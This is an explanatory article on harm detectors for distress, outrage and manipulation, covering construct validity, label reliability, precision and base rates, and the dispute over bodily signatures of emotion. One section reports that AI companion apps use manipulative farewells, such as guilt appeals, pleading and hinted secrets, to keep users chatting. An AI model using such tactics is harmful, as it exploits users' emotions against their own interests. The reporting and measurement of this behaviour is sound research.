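# Harm detectors and contested theories of manipulation, distress and outrage

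## What a harm detector measures

A harm detector is a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) that flags messages, conversations or people as showing some harm. Social platforms have long used harm detectors to find abuse in users' comments, and chatbot developers now run them on conversations with AI. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

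Distress, moral outrage and manipulation are difficult targets for a classifier because nobody can observe them directly and the people who study them disagree about what they are. Psychologists have argued for decades over whether an emotion leaves a recognisable pattern in the body, and philosophers over what separates manipulation from ordinary persuasion. A detector still returns a score, but while experts disagree about the state, it is unclear what the detector has learned to find.

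### From construct to action

Psychologists use the word construct for an attribute, such as distress, that a test is meant to measure but nobody can observe. People can observe only indicators of it, such as a word, a heart rate or an answer on a questionnaire. The developer of a detector has to get from the construct to a decision about a particular conversation, and a theory of the harm can affect almost every step.

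The first step is a written definition. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a distinction from the social sciences between the "background concept", the loose set of meanings people attach to a word, and the "systematized concept", an explicit definition that ties the word to observable things. Theory enters most openly in this definition, and the choice can affect the result more than all the later steps. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, ran one classifier over 620,699 ChatGPT conversations and counted those about mental health under two definitions. The narrow definition required an identifiable real person who explicitly sought help for a psychological problem. The broad one required only that mental health come up, even peripherally. The narrow count was 1,317 conversations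 (0.21%) and the broad count was 30,394 (4.90%), a 23-fold difference that reflects the definitions rather than a mistake in either count.

Raters then label a set of examples, and the developer treats their labels as the right answers. Where the written definition doesn't settle a case, raters use their own. Wallach and colleagues point to two widely used benchmarks of stereotyping in language models, whose general definitions left crowdworkers to decide whether a factually true generalisation about a group is a stereotype. OpenAI goes further by writing "taxonomies", detailed guides to sensitive conversations and to good and bad replies, and having outside clinicians review its definitions. This at least puts the theory in writing, so someone can object to it.

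The developer then trains the classifier, adjusting it until its scores match the labels. The classifier can use any feature that predicts them. If raters marked messages as distressed mostly when the word "alone" appeared, it could score well by detecting only that word. The developer's theory of the harm affects which inputs the classifier receives. A developer who thinks distress shows in the body will supply heart rates, while one who thinks it lies in how people interpret their situation will supply the whole conversation. Some developers now skip this training and instead give a general-purpose language model the written definition and ask whether a case meets it. The model then uses whatever notion of the harm it absorbed from its own training text to fill gaps in the definition that a human rater would otherwise have filled.

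A threshold turns the classifier's score into a flag. Choosing it mostly means weighing missed cases against false alarms, but on any theory that treats distress as a matter of degree, the threshold also determines how much distress counts.

The last step is acting on what the detector finds. OpenAI directs some users to crisis helplines and routes sensitive conversations to safer models. A platform might hide a comment, and a researcher might only count the case. Which action helps depends on the person's state. McBain and colleagues recommend separating crisis conversations, which call for escalation, from clinically framed requests for help, where accuracy and referral matter, and from general emotional talk, where the worry may be dependence on the chatbot.

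### Message, person and outcome

Detectors also differ in their input. A message-side detector takes what someone said to a person. A person-side detector takes evidence of that person's state, from their own words, voice or pulse. An outcome detector takes what the person then believes or does.

Suppose a woman tells a companion app, a chatbot that plays a friend or partner, that she is going to bed. The app replies that it waited all day for her and that it supposes it will spend the night alone, then asks if she is upset with it. She feels guilty, writes "I'm fine", and keeps chatting for another 15 minutes.

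A message-side detector with a list of cues (features that its developer has marked in advance as manipulative, such as an appeal to guilt) flags the app's reply. It would flag the same reply if she had asked for a clingy character and found the performance funny. The person-side detector has only the words "I'm fine", which deny that she feels guilty. A classifier that relies on wording alone would not flag them, while one whose raters had read the whole exchange might. A classifier that used her heart rate would work only if guilt had a bodily pattern distinct from that of irritation or climbing the stairs. On a theory that defines guilt as what people report, "I'm fine" means she does not feel guilty. The outcome detector records fifteen extra minutes. She might have stayed anyway, so the figure means little without a comparison to similar users who got a plain goodnight, which a single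 chat cannot provide.

Real companion apps use the tactic in this invented example. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, collected replies to 1,200 farewells from six companion apps. On five of the apps, 37.4% of replies contained a manipulative tactic by their coding; the sixth, a wellness app, produced none. They then had 1,161 adults chat with a bot for fifteen minutes, say goodbye, and receive either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative ones. The farewell in which the bot pleaded that it existed solely for the user raised the average number of further messages from 0.23 to 0.93. Participants also rated how guilty they had felt, and guilt explained none of the extra engagement under any tactic. Anger explained some of it, as did curiosity when the bot hinted at something left unsaid. Someone coding the messages would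 thus have marked an appeal to guilt, but guilt did not cause the change in behaviour. De Freitas and colleagues had half expected this result from a single conversation with an unfamiliar bot, and a user who had been attached to a bot for months might respond differently.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes process harm, the attempt to get round a person's reasoning, from outcome harm, a resulting change of belief or behaviour that damages the person's interests. It estimates process harm by propensity, how often a model uses manipulative cues, and outcome harm by efficacy, how often people's beliefs or behaviour change after talking to the model. Across nine studies with 10,101 participants, propensity did not consistently predict efficacy. The efficacy measure also counts changes produced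 by honest persuasion, so it is a rough measure of manipulative success, but the result is still evidence against counting cues instead of measuring how people respond. The distinction also matters legally, because the European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

### Counting a detector's errors

Four quantities describe how well a detector performs, and all of them suppose that somebody knows the right answer for each case. Sensitivity, which machine-learning researchers call recall, is the share of true cases that the detector flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves alone. Precision is the share of flags that are true, and the base rate is the share of all cases that are true. As Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, set out,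 the other three determine precision:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. Lowering the detector's threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. Using the same detector on a population where the harm is rarer should leave sensitivity and specificity roughly unchanged, but precision falls because more of the cases are harmless, and each harmless case can produce a false alarm. OpenAI accepts some false positives because the conversations that worry it most are extremely rare, and a detector strict enough to avoid false alarms would miss too many of them.

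People find this hard. In *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026), 30 physicians and 56 students tried eight such problems. Between 65% and 93% of participants got each problem wrong, and the physicians did not score significantly better than the students. Earlier research traces the usual errors to confusing sensitivity with precision and to neglecting the base rate.

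Rarity also makes a detector harder to check. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations in which the chatbot Claude might undermine users' judgement, oversampled conversations that a first classifier had rated severe, because an ordinary sample would have contained too few of them. This is sensible, but a detector's precision will look better in an enriched sample than in everyday traffic.

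Validating a detector also requires a way to tell which cases are true ones. Monaghan and colleagues work through a test for prostate cancer with biopsy as the "gold standard", and even there they assume for simplicity that the biopsy is always correct. Distress has no equivalent of a biopsy, so a validation study of a distress detector relies on labels to identify the true cases, and those labels are further judgements about the same transcripts.

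### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem in the early 1950s, when a committee of the American Psychological Association was drafting standards for published tests. The committee introduced the term "construct validity", which means roughly how far the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended construct. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, developed the idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). An employer who uses a block puzzle to predict job performance only needs to compare puzzle scores with performance. Construct validity becomes the issue when no available criterion, or standard of comparison, fully captures what the test is meant to measure.

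Their example is a test X whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation justifies using X to predict sweating, but concluding that X measures proneness to anxiety takes more evidence, because X might measure academic ambition instead. X also correlates with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with an existing anxiety scale (0.68). It hardly correlates with social class or vocational aim, which is evidence against the ambition interpretation. This pattern supports the anxiety interpretation only if the current theory of anxiety accounts for it.

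Harm detectors are hard to validate when theories of the harm conflict. Cronbach and Meehl observe that when two measures that should agree do not, the correlation alone is not enough to tell whether the fault is in either measure or in the idea of the construct. If one school expects distress to show in heart rate and another does not, a detector whose scores are unrelated to heart rate fails by the first school's theory and passes by the second's.

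The criterion used to validate a test may be no better than the test. Cronbach and Meehl imagine checking a supposed sign of "compulsive rigidity", a patient's counting the dots in a test figure, against a psychiatrist's rating. The psychiatrist has rated one easy-going patient as rigid partly because he straightened a desk blotter. A clinician's label on a chat transcript may rest on equally slight evidence. Still, instruments sometimes become more accurate than the judgements first used to calibrate them, as the thermometer did with the sense of touch, so it remains an open question whether a detector needs a settled theory.

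*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought these ideas into machine learning. One of its cases concerns models that select American patients for extra-care programmes. The programmes were for people with the greatest needs, but the models predicted future costs, which are far easier to record. Black and white patients with similar past needs had very different costs because their access to care differed. In one model only 18% of the patients selected were Black, and predicting costs more accurately would not have fixed this.

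Jacobs and Wallach divide validity into seven aspects. Four concern meaning: whether scores look plausible (face validity), whether the measure covers the construct and nothing else (content), whether it agrees with other sound measures (convergent), and whether it avoids tracking constructs it shouldn't (discriminant). The other three are whether scores predict related facts (predictive), whether they support known hypotheses (hypothesis), and what effects their use has (consequential). Agreement between two measures is weak evidence of validity if they share a flaw, as when two crime-risk scores both count arrests as crimes.

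Content validity is especially hard to establish for a contested construct, since a single measure can hardly cover meanings that conflict. Some traditions require researchers to settle on one meaning first. Jacobs and Wallach ask only that researchers state which meaning they are using. Wallach and colleagues complain that machine-learning researchers often omit even that and go straight from the background concept to an instrument. They also object that the usual check against a labelled dataset is only one narrow test of validity among many.

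The definition of validity is disputed. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), a paper on language models that grade text, contrasts the view that validity is a property of how scores are interpreted with the view that it is a causal claim, that the attribute being measured produces the score. As a practical test, the paper proposes that an edit to the text should change the verdict if and only if it changes that attribute.

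### Reliable labels and valid ones

A label is reliable if a second rater, or the same rater on another day, would give it again, and valid if it identifies what it is meant to identify. Researchers often report reliability as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance and is zero at chance level and one for perfect agreement. This correction matters when the harm is rare. McBain and colleagues' two reviewers agreed on 94% of conversations, but their kappa was 0.65 because most of the conversations had nothing to do with mental health and were easy to agree on.

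A harm detector can be very consistent and still measure the wrong thing. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) used Claude Haiku 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, to label 1.25 million news comments as toxic or not. When Haiku labeled about 60,000 of the comments again, only 2.4% of its flags changed (kappa 0.93). But among comments that human raters had called non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic but did not flag the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Because people address each other more often deep in a thread, Haiku's labels show toxicity rising with each level of reply, while the human labels show a slight decline.

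All seven language models that Yue and Vance tried over-flagged "you", and checking overall agreement with human labels would not have exposed the problem. Yue and Vance prove that toxicity could still appear to rise or fall with depth when a labeler has a kappa of 0.9 against the human labels. They compare the models with a majority vote of crowd raters, so they establish that the models depart from the crowd's idea of toxicity, but not whether that idea is right.

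The same caution applies to agreement among people. De Freitas and colleagues' two coders first settled on six categories, one of which covers pressing the user to respond by asking questions. They then agreed almost perfectly about the farewell messages (0.91 to 1 on a similar scale, depending on the app). Their agreement shows that the categories are easy to apply, but whether a question at the moment of goodbye is manipulation depends on the definition one accepts. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed only 71–77% of the time. Some of their disagreement may reflect real differences of professional opinion, and a stricter rulebook would raise the figure without resolving those differences.

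## What it would mean for an emotion to have a bodily signature

Distress detectors lack an independent check on raters' labels. If distress produced a distinctive pattern in the body, a recording of that pattern could provide one. The dispute over whether any emotion produces such a pattern is more than a century old, and most of it concerns the autonomic nervous system, which regulates the heart, gut and sweat glands without deliberate control.

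### Consistency and specificity

A signature is a bodily pattern that appears in most instances of a state (consistency) and not in other states (specificity). These two tests correspond to a detector's sensitivity and specificity, with the bodily pattern serving as the detector's flag. Researchers disagree about how strict the tests should be. Lindquist, Siegel and colleagues (2013), in *The Hundred-Year Emotion War*, require a change that occurs in every instance of one emotion and in no other emotion. Hoemann, Khan and colleagues (2020), in *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience*, require only that the pattern appear in many instances of an emotion, across people and situations, and no more often than chance in other emotions.

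A bodily pattern can be consistent in an emotion without being specific to it. In *The James-Lange Theory of Emotions*, the physiologist Walter Cannon (1927) listed what happens inside the body in great excitement: the heart speeds up, the pupils widen, digestion stops, blood sugar rises and hairs stand on end. These changes are consistent in strong fear, but they also occur in rage, and fever, cold, suffocation and low blood sugar cause many of them too. A detector that used this pattern would catch most episodes of fear but raise frequent false alarms. A sign can also be specific without being consistent. Suppose a man whistles through his teeth only when he is angry, but does so just one time in ten. A detector that relied on the whistle would nearly always be right when it reported anger, but it would miss nine in ten episodes of his anger.

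Most real patterns would fall between these extremes, and then the base rate matters. Suppose a pattern appears in 80% of angry moments and 20% of all others. In an experiment where half the recordings come from angry people, 80% of the recordings that show the pattern come from angry people. If a wristband's wearer is angry only 5% of the time, that share drops to about 17%. A pattern could therefore be good evidence for a theory of anger and still make a poor anger detector.

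### Feeling as perception of the body

William James argued in *What is an Emotion?* (1884) that bodily changes come before the emotion, reversing the common-sense order. On his account, we meet a bear and tremble, and our fear is the feeling of the trembling and other bodily changes as they occur. He asked readers to imagine rage without the flushed face, the heaving chest and the urge to act. He thought only a cold judgement that somebody deserves punishment would remain.

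On this theory, different feelings must come with different bodily changes. James thought that so many organs take part in emotion that every shade of it could have a unique "bodily reverberation". This does not imply that all angers share a pattern, because irritation with a colleague and fury at a thief are different shades. Modern opponents of signatures count James as a predecessor.

Cannon objected that the organs respond too uniformly to distinguish one emotion from another. If emotions were sensations from the organs, fear would feel like rage, and both would feel like a chill. People who received adrenaline injections had palpitations and trembled, but some reported feeling only "as if afraid", and fewer developed real emotion. Other psychologists replied that the distinguishing changes might lie in the skeletal muscles. Cannon pointed out that James had given the muscles only a minor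 part. But anyone who believed in signatures could still make this reply, since failing to find a signature in some organs does not rule one out elsewhere in the body.

### Basic emotions

The best-known modern argument for bodily signatures is evolutionary. People and their ancestors have repeatedly faced dangers, losses and rivals, and an animal that can quickly ready its body for each has an advantage. Ekman (1992), in *An Argument for Basic Emotions*, holds that anger, fear, sadness, enjoyment, disgust and surprise evolved to deal with such recurring tasks. Such an emotion starts quickly, without being chosen, and coordinates the face, the body and behaviour. Ekman therefore expects each to have a distinctive physiology as well as a distinctive expression.

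Ekman does not expect every anger to look the same, because he treats each basic emotion as a family of states. Every member of a family shares a theme, while individual biology, learning and the occasion produce variations. He and Wallace Friesen described more than 60 angry expressions, all with lowered and drawn-together brows, a raised upper eyelid and a tightened muscle in the lips. Ekman called his paper more a research agenda than a theory, and admitted that the evidence on which facial movements belong to the theme was "far from conclusive". His later paper, *What is Meant by Calling Emotions Basic* (2011), keeps the families but lists at least 12 characteristics that distinguish them, up from nine.

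*The Autonomic Nervous System and Emotion* (2014) distinguishes two claims that evolutionary theories of this sort make about the body. Specificity is the claim that different emotions activate different autonomic patterns. Coherence is the claim that an emotion coordinates bodily activity with facial expression and feeling. A detector that combines a camera with a heart monitor benefits most if coherence holds, because otherwise the two readings will often conflict.

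*Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) attributes a weaker signature view to the psychologist Robert Levenson. On this view, the signatures exist, but looking at photographs in a laboratory is too weak an experience to evoke them. They should appear in real life and in the strongest experiments, so results will differ between studies. This is a reasonable worry, since experimenters can't make volunteers fear for their lives. But weak inductions are also a problem for the opposing view. Hoemann and colleagues think they may hide some of the variation that strong emotions show in everyday situations.

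Some researchers think bodily signatures exist but don't match everyday emotion categories. Scarantino and Griffiths (2011), in *Don’t Give Up on Basic Emotions*, argue that the words "anger" and "fear" do not pick out biologically basic emotions, although some forms of anger and fear are basic. On this view, a sudden rage might have a signature while a resentment that lasts for months has none. The review *Autonomic nervous system activity in emotion* (2010) is consistent with this view, since it reports considerable specificity when researchers divide emotions into subtypes.

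### Appraisal theories

Appraisal theorists begin with how a person interprets an event. In one account that Ekman cites, anger follows when somebody causes the loss of a goal, and fear when a person expects not to reach one. This explains why the same redundancy notice enrages one employee and frightens another.

Appraisal theorists disagree about what their theories imply for the body. Ira Roseman holds that appraisals cause distinct emotions, and Siegel and colleagues class his theory with Ekman's as a strong signature view. Klaus Scherer proposes that people make a series of checks, such as whether an event is new, whether it obstructs a goal and whether they can cope with it. In his theory, each answer changes the body, so a bodily pattern belongs to a combination of answers, and "anger" is a name for some common combinations. Other theorists, such as Gerald Clore and Andrew Ortony,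 use appraisals to describe emotions rather than to explain what causes them, and Siegel and colleagues group them with the opponents of signatures.

### The population view

Lisa Feldman Barrett, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, developed the theory of constructed emotion. According to this theory, the brain prepares the body for whatever action the situation seems to require. Heart activity follows the energy demands of what a person is doing or about to do, and angry people do different things. Variation between episodes of anger is therefore useful to the person, and a researcher who averages it away loses part of what needs explaining.

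The theory includes the population view, which holds that instances of an emotion category vary and need not share a bodily pattern. Barrett and her colleagues borrow the idea from Darwin, who treated a species as a population of differing individuals. An average can describe such a group without describing any member of it. For example, the average middle-class American family had 3.13 people in 2014, though no actual family did. On this view, instances of anger belong together because people treat them as alike for some purpose.

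Lindquist and colleagues regard pleasantness and arousal as ingredients that become anger or fear only when the person makes sense of them in context. Even these ingredients can vary within one emotion, as when a rider enjoys being afraid on a roller coaster. Critics often take the theory to reduce emotions to these two ingredients, but Lindquist and colleagues reject this reading. They also don't think emotions are illusions.

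The views make different predictions about anger:

| View | Variation among angry episodes | Overlap with fear | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong signature view | Small, around a pattern that theorists can specify in advance | Little, across the pattern as a whole | Strong, unsuppressed anger with no shared pattern |
| Weak signature view | Small when anger is intense, but results differ between experiments | Little when both emotions are intense | Intense everyday anger with no shared pattern |
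| Scherer's appraisal theory | Follows differences in how people interpret events | Wherever anger and fear share an appraisal, such as a blocked goal | Matching appraisals with unrelated bodily changes |
| Population view | Large, and follows the situation and the action | Considerable | One pattern that recurs in anger across people and situations, and rarely elsewhere |

### Shouting, freezing, crying and laughing

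Siegel and colleagues begin with ordinary causes of anger: another driver cuts you off, a partner has been unfaithful, a restaurant overcooks your fish. You might shout, cry, freeze or laugh. On the strong signature view, you are in the same central state each time, and the same autonomic pattern should accompany all four reactions.

A man might go still and silent when his colleague gets the promotion he expected. A defender of signatures can say that he is suppressing his anger and that the effort hides its bodily pattern. Ekman does expect controlled anger to look different from uncontrolled anger. The man may also be partly afraid, so the recording shows a mixture of anger and fear. Scarantino and Griffiths's position also allows that his anger may be one of the forms that are not biologically basic. Any of these explanations could be true of some people who freeze, but it is a problem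 if a researcher chooses among them only after seeing that the pattern is missing.

On the population view, the silent man can be angry even though his body is prepared for holding still, but then something other than his body must make his state anger. Siegel and colleagues answer that the similarity between instances is in the mind of whoever groups them, and that people collectively decide where the category ends. This does not settle whether the man is angry when he denies it and his wife insists that he is. A developer would have to decide, because every recording needs a label.

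### How easily evidence could refute each view

Researchers have repeatedly failed to find widespread support for signatures, and Siegel and colleagues complain that many of them attribute the failures to error. Defenders of signatures allow for variation from chance, differences between nervous systems, social rules about showing emotion, efforts to control it, different methods of inducing it and faulty measurement, so hardly any amount of variation could count against the theory.

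The complaint is a fair criticism of how researchers have used the theory, but it does not show that the theory is untestable, because each explanation can be checked. If differences in method cause the scatter, experiments with identical methods should agree, but Siegel and colleagues cite two that used the same music and films and found different patterns. A theorist can also name the pattern beforehand and risk being wrong. Lindquist and colleagues criticise a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier results) of 687 studies for neglecting this. The meta-analysis was presented as support for distinct emotions, but it tested only whether each emotion produced some change, without predicting the direction, so either a rise or a fall in heart rate during anger would count as a success.

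The weak signature view is harder to test, because its defenders can always explain a missing pattern by saying that the emotion was too mild. Researchers therefore need a measure of intensity that does not depend on the pattern, such as participants' own ratings. Levenson has also suggested that the signatures may emerge fully only when researchers record the gut's own nervous system, which is extremely difficult. He may be right, but his suggestion resembles the reply about muscles that Cannon encountered in the 1920s.

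The population view isn't obviously easier to refute. As Siegel and colleagues describe its predictions, it is compatible with an average bodily change in anger and with none. It also allows a statistical pattern that distinguishes anger from other emotions, as long as the pattern need not appear in every instance. It rules out small variation around a shared pattern. Their meta-analysis found wide variation, which is a problem for the strong signature view, but badly controlled experiments would also produce wide variation.

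There is less evidence for the population view's distinctive claim, that the variation follows the situation. Siegel and colleagues note that very few studies deliberately vary the situation. Hoemann and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the meta-analysis, concede that pooling studies cannot rigorously test the view. Researchers could test it better by making people angry in situations that call for different actions and predicting the bodily changes each action needs. If the bodily changes in people about to shout differed only at random from those in people holding still, Barrett's theory would no longer explain the variation.

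### Many-to-one mapping

Population theorists expect some variation even when the situation stays the same. Their reason is many-to-one mapping, or degeneracy: different patterns or mechanisms can produce or make up the same kind of state. Siegel and colleagues take the concept from the biologists Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally, who wrote in 2001 about dissimilar biological structures that perform the same function. The genetic code is a simple case, since several different three-letter sequences of DNA specify the same amino acid. Applied to anger, it would mean that a driver whom someone cuts off at the same junction on two mornings could be just as angry both times, with a racing heart on Monday and a steady one on Tuesday. (Causes can work this way too, as when anger and curiosity both keep a user chatting, but here the patterns belong to the emotion itself.)

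Measurement noise also makes recordings of anger differ, but a second heart monitor would not show the same random errors. If two monitors both show that the driver's heart raced on Monday and not on Tuesday, the difference is in the driver. More data helps with noise because random errors tend to cancel out, but averaging the driver's two mornings would give a moderately fast heart rate that she had on neither day.

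Cannon observed that one bodily pattern can accompany many emotions. This causes false alarms, because a racing heart may mean fear or a fever. One emotion can also come with many patterns, which causes missed cases, because anger can occur without a racing heart. Both could well be true, and Hoemann and colleagues predicted such a many-to-many relationship.

Degeneracy sounds similar to multiple realisability, the view in philosophy of mind that a mental state such as pain could exist in creatures built very differently from us, perhaps an octopus or a machine. That view could be true even if every human in pain showed an identical bodily pattern. Degeneracy, as emotion researchers use the term, is a claim about how bodily patterns vary between people and within one person, and recordings could show that it is false.

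### What each view allows a detector to do

If the strong signature view is right, a person-side detector could identify an emotion from sensor data alone, without any information about what had happened. A model trained on students in Boston should also work on pensioners in Nairobi. Its output could be grounds for rejecting a rater's judgment or a user's denial of being angry.

On the weak view, the same device could work only for intense emotion. Its developer would have to train it on strong episodes from daily life, and it could miss a user in quiet, persistent distress. If only some forms of anger have signatures, as Scarantino and Griffiths suggest, a sensor might reliably detect sudden rage, but the developer would be wrong to sell it as a detector of anger in general.

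*A Pattern Theory of Self* (Gallagher, 2013) describes another intermediate position, on which an emotion is a cluster of features: bodily processes, actions, expressions, feelings, thoughts, the thing the emotion is about and the situation. No single feature is necessary, and different combinations can be enough for an emotion. A detector built on this theory would combine many kinds of evidence and would not rule out an emotion just because one kind, such as a raised pulse, was missing. Better sensors would not resolve some borderline cases, because the theory leaves them undecided.

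If appraisal theories are right, it makes sense for a detector to use what people say about their circumstances. This approach suits a chatbot, whose users often explain whom they blame and whether they can cope. On Scherer's theory, a person's pulse could still be evidence about particular appraisals.

On the population view, no sensor can recognise anger in general without information about the context. A classifier might still do well on the people and settings it was trained on, but Siegel and colleagues explain why this would not show that anger has a bodily signature. Suppose that half of all angry episodes only raise the heart rate, by 10 beats a minute, and the other half only warm the skin, by one degree, while fear lowers one or the other by the same amounts, also half the time each. On average, anger then raises the heart rate by five beats a minute and skin temperature by half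 a degree, and fear does the opposite. A program that assigns each episode to the nearer average classifies all of them correctly, even though no angry person shows the average pattern for anger.

Hoemann and colleagues' study shows some of the difficulty of training a separate detector for each user. The researchers had 52 people wear heart monitors and motion sensors for about 14 days each. When a wearer's heart rhythm changed sharply without any movement to explain it, a phone prompted them to describe their feeling in their own words. In each of the 46 people with enough usable data, they found three to eight recurring patterns of heart activity. The patterns did not match the words people used. One participant used "tired", "calm", "uncomfortable" and "bored" for moments in all four of their patterns.

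The study recorded only the heart and circulation, so skin, breathing or facial measurements might have separated the feelings better. One participant used 147 different words, and some of them probably came up too rarely to show a stable pattern. Still, even a detector that learned each person's own patterns and words from the heart alone would often have confused boredom with calm.

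## What recordings of the body and face show

One of the best-known experiments supporting the idea that emotions have bodily signatures had only 16 participants, most of them professional actors. In *Autonomic Nervous System Activity Distinguishes among Emotions*, Ekman, Levenson and Friesen (1983) asked them to relive emotional memories. In a separate task, participants moved their facial muscles one at a time to form an expression such as an angry scowl, following instructions that never named the emotion. Heart rate rose more in anger, fear and sadness than in happiness, disgust and surprise. Neither heart rate nor finger temperature alone could identify anger, but together they could separate it from fear, because the heart sped up in both and the fingers warmed more in anger.

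A result from so few people needs repeating. Siegel and colleagues include the experiment's heart-rate results, but no others, in their meta-analysis. They convert them to a scale that resembles a correlation, where zero means no change from rest. Anger scored 0.25, fear 0.13, happiness and sadness 0.09 each, and disgust −0.05. Their formula for sampling error gives a study of 16 people a margin of about 0.54 either way, which is too wide to rank the five emotions. Half of the original argument depended on finger temperature, but temperature accounts for only six of the several hundred effect sizes in the meta-analysis, from three studies. The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence about heart and sweat gland activity but almost no evidence about whether anger warms the fingers.

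### The case for distinct patterns

Sylvia Kreibig recounts in *Autonomic nervous system activity in emotion* that separate nerve pathways run to each organ and tissue, with very little cross-talk, and that the nervous system can engage them selectively. Physiologists no longer accept Cannon's argument that the organs respond too uniformly to distinguish one emotion from another. The body can produce distinct patterns, but this does not establish whether emotions produce them.

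Kreibig reviewed 134 publications and found considerable specificity in the bodily changes that accompany emotions, provided she divided the emotions into subtypes. Disgust at contamination, for example, came with different bodily changes from disgust at a mutilated body. She also describes the psychologist Gerhard Stemmler's argument that emotions with different goals should prepare the body differently before a person acts. Experimenters have seen such preparation even in paralysed animals, so movement cannot be its only cause. Stemmler's own meta-analysis compared fear with anger, which is a hard test because both are unpleasant, agitated states. Kreibig reports that he found considerable specificity, while Siegel and colleagues describe the same work as finding some consistency and substantial variation. Both descriptions could be accurate, since two emotions can differ on average while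 their instances overlap.

Kreibig summarised each emotion by its "modal" response, roughly the one that most studies reported. Siegel and colleagues object that she gave no numerical rule for what counted as modal and did not weight studies by size, so an experiment on ten people could count as much as one on a hundred. Dividing an emotion into subtypes also leaves fewer studies in each group, and with enough small groups some will differ by chance. If the subtypes are real, the developer of a disgust detector would need to find a pattern for each, and a device built to detect only the contamination pattern would miss people looking at a wound.

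### Pooling two hundred studies

Siegel and colleagues pooled 202 laboratory studies from 1950 to 2013, with 8,443 participants. In each study, researchers induced an emotion in healthy adults and compared their bodily activity with a resting baseline. The meta-analysis left out experiments in which researchers told participants to control their feelings, so such instructions cannot explain its results, although some participants may have controlled their feelings on their own.

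On average, the emotions changed the body, but none of the following changes was specific to one emotion. Heart rate rose by 0.52 standard deviations (SD) in anger and 0.49 in fear. Sweat-gland responses rose by 0.45 to 0.61 SD in all five emotions studied. Breathing quickened about as much in happiness (0.47 SD) as in sadness (0.41). The largest change was faster breathing in anger (1.47 SD), but that average comes from only five results, and breathing also quickened in fear (0.91). Even neutral material raised people's systolic blood pressure (0.32 SD).

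The results were not very consistent either. For heart rate in fear, heterogeneity was 83%, meaning that 83% of the variation between results went beyond what chance differences between samples would produce. With results this varied, the average rise of half a standard deviation is a poor guide to how much heart rate will rise in another group of frightened people.

Most of the average changes are significant and roughly half of the combinations of emotion and bodily measure vary substantially between studies, though the paper gives two sets of percentages for these findings. In the abstract, the average change is significant for 59.4% of combinations, and heterogeneity is at least 30% for 54%. The results section gives 62.8% and 45.7%, or 22 and 16 of the 35 combinations with enough data. The abstract's figures appear to come from a slightly different count. The full table of results has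 37 combinations with more than four effect sizes, including those for neutral material. Of these, 22 have a significant average change and 20 have heterogeneity of at least 30%, which matches the abstract to within rounding.

Defenders of signatures often attribute such variation to differences in method. Siegel and colleagues coded many of these differences, including whether experimenters used films or memories to induce emotion, how long the induction lasted and how carefully they recorded the body. No group of features explained more than 5% of the variation for any emotion. This weakens the defence but doesn't refute it, because the codes were coarse and very few studies recorded whether participants were holding back what they felt.

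The true averages may also be smaller than the published ones. If journals had strongly favoured significant results, the average effect would fall from 0.51 to 0.35 for anger and from 0.30 to 0.14 for sadness.

### Detecting anger from all the measures at once

Averaging each measure separately would miss a signature that combines several measures, such as a fast heartbeat with warm fingers. Siegel and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on all the measures together. Each of its 241 cases was one emotion in one study, represented by the participants' average bodily changes. They split the cases into ten parts and tested the classifier on each part after training it on the other nine.

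| Emotion induced | Cases | Classified correctly | Classified as anger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 75 | 46 (61%) | 46 |
| Sadness | 43 | 14 (33%) | 9 |
| Happiness | 39 | 5 (13%) | 11 |
| Fear | 37 | 4 (11%) | 11 |
| Neutral | 29 | 2 (7%) | 9 |
| Disgust | 18 | 5 (28%) | 3 |
| All | 241 | 76 (32%) | 89 |

The classifier got 76 cases right, or 31.5%. Anger was so common in the data that a program that always answered "anger" would have got 75 right. Guessing at random among the six categories would have got about 17% right. The classifier was still a little better than the program that always answered "anger", because its sensitivity averaged over the six categories was 25%, compared with 17% for that program. But it labelled fear as anger nearly three times as often as it labelled fear correctly.

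The classifier did best on anger. As an anger detector, it caught 46 of the 75 anger cases, a sensitivity of 61%. It wrongly flagged 43 of the 166 other cases, for a specificity of 74%. Of its 89 anger flags, 46 were correct, a precision of 52%.

That precision depends on a test set in which 31% of the cases were anger. If anger were present in only 1% of cases, there would be 100 cases of anger in every 10,000. The detector would flag about 61 of them, along with about 2,564 of the other 9,900 cases. Only 61 of its 2,625 flags would be right, a precision of about 2%.

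The classifier in this calculation sorted study averages rather than individuals, so the result does not predict how a wristband would perform. Averaging removes much of the noise in individual recordings, so if people shared a pattern for anger, it should have been easier to see in the averages. The poor result is therefore evidence against a shared pattern. But averaging also erases any pattern that differs from person to person, so the result is not evidence for or against a detector's ability to learn one person's anger.

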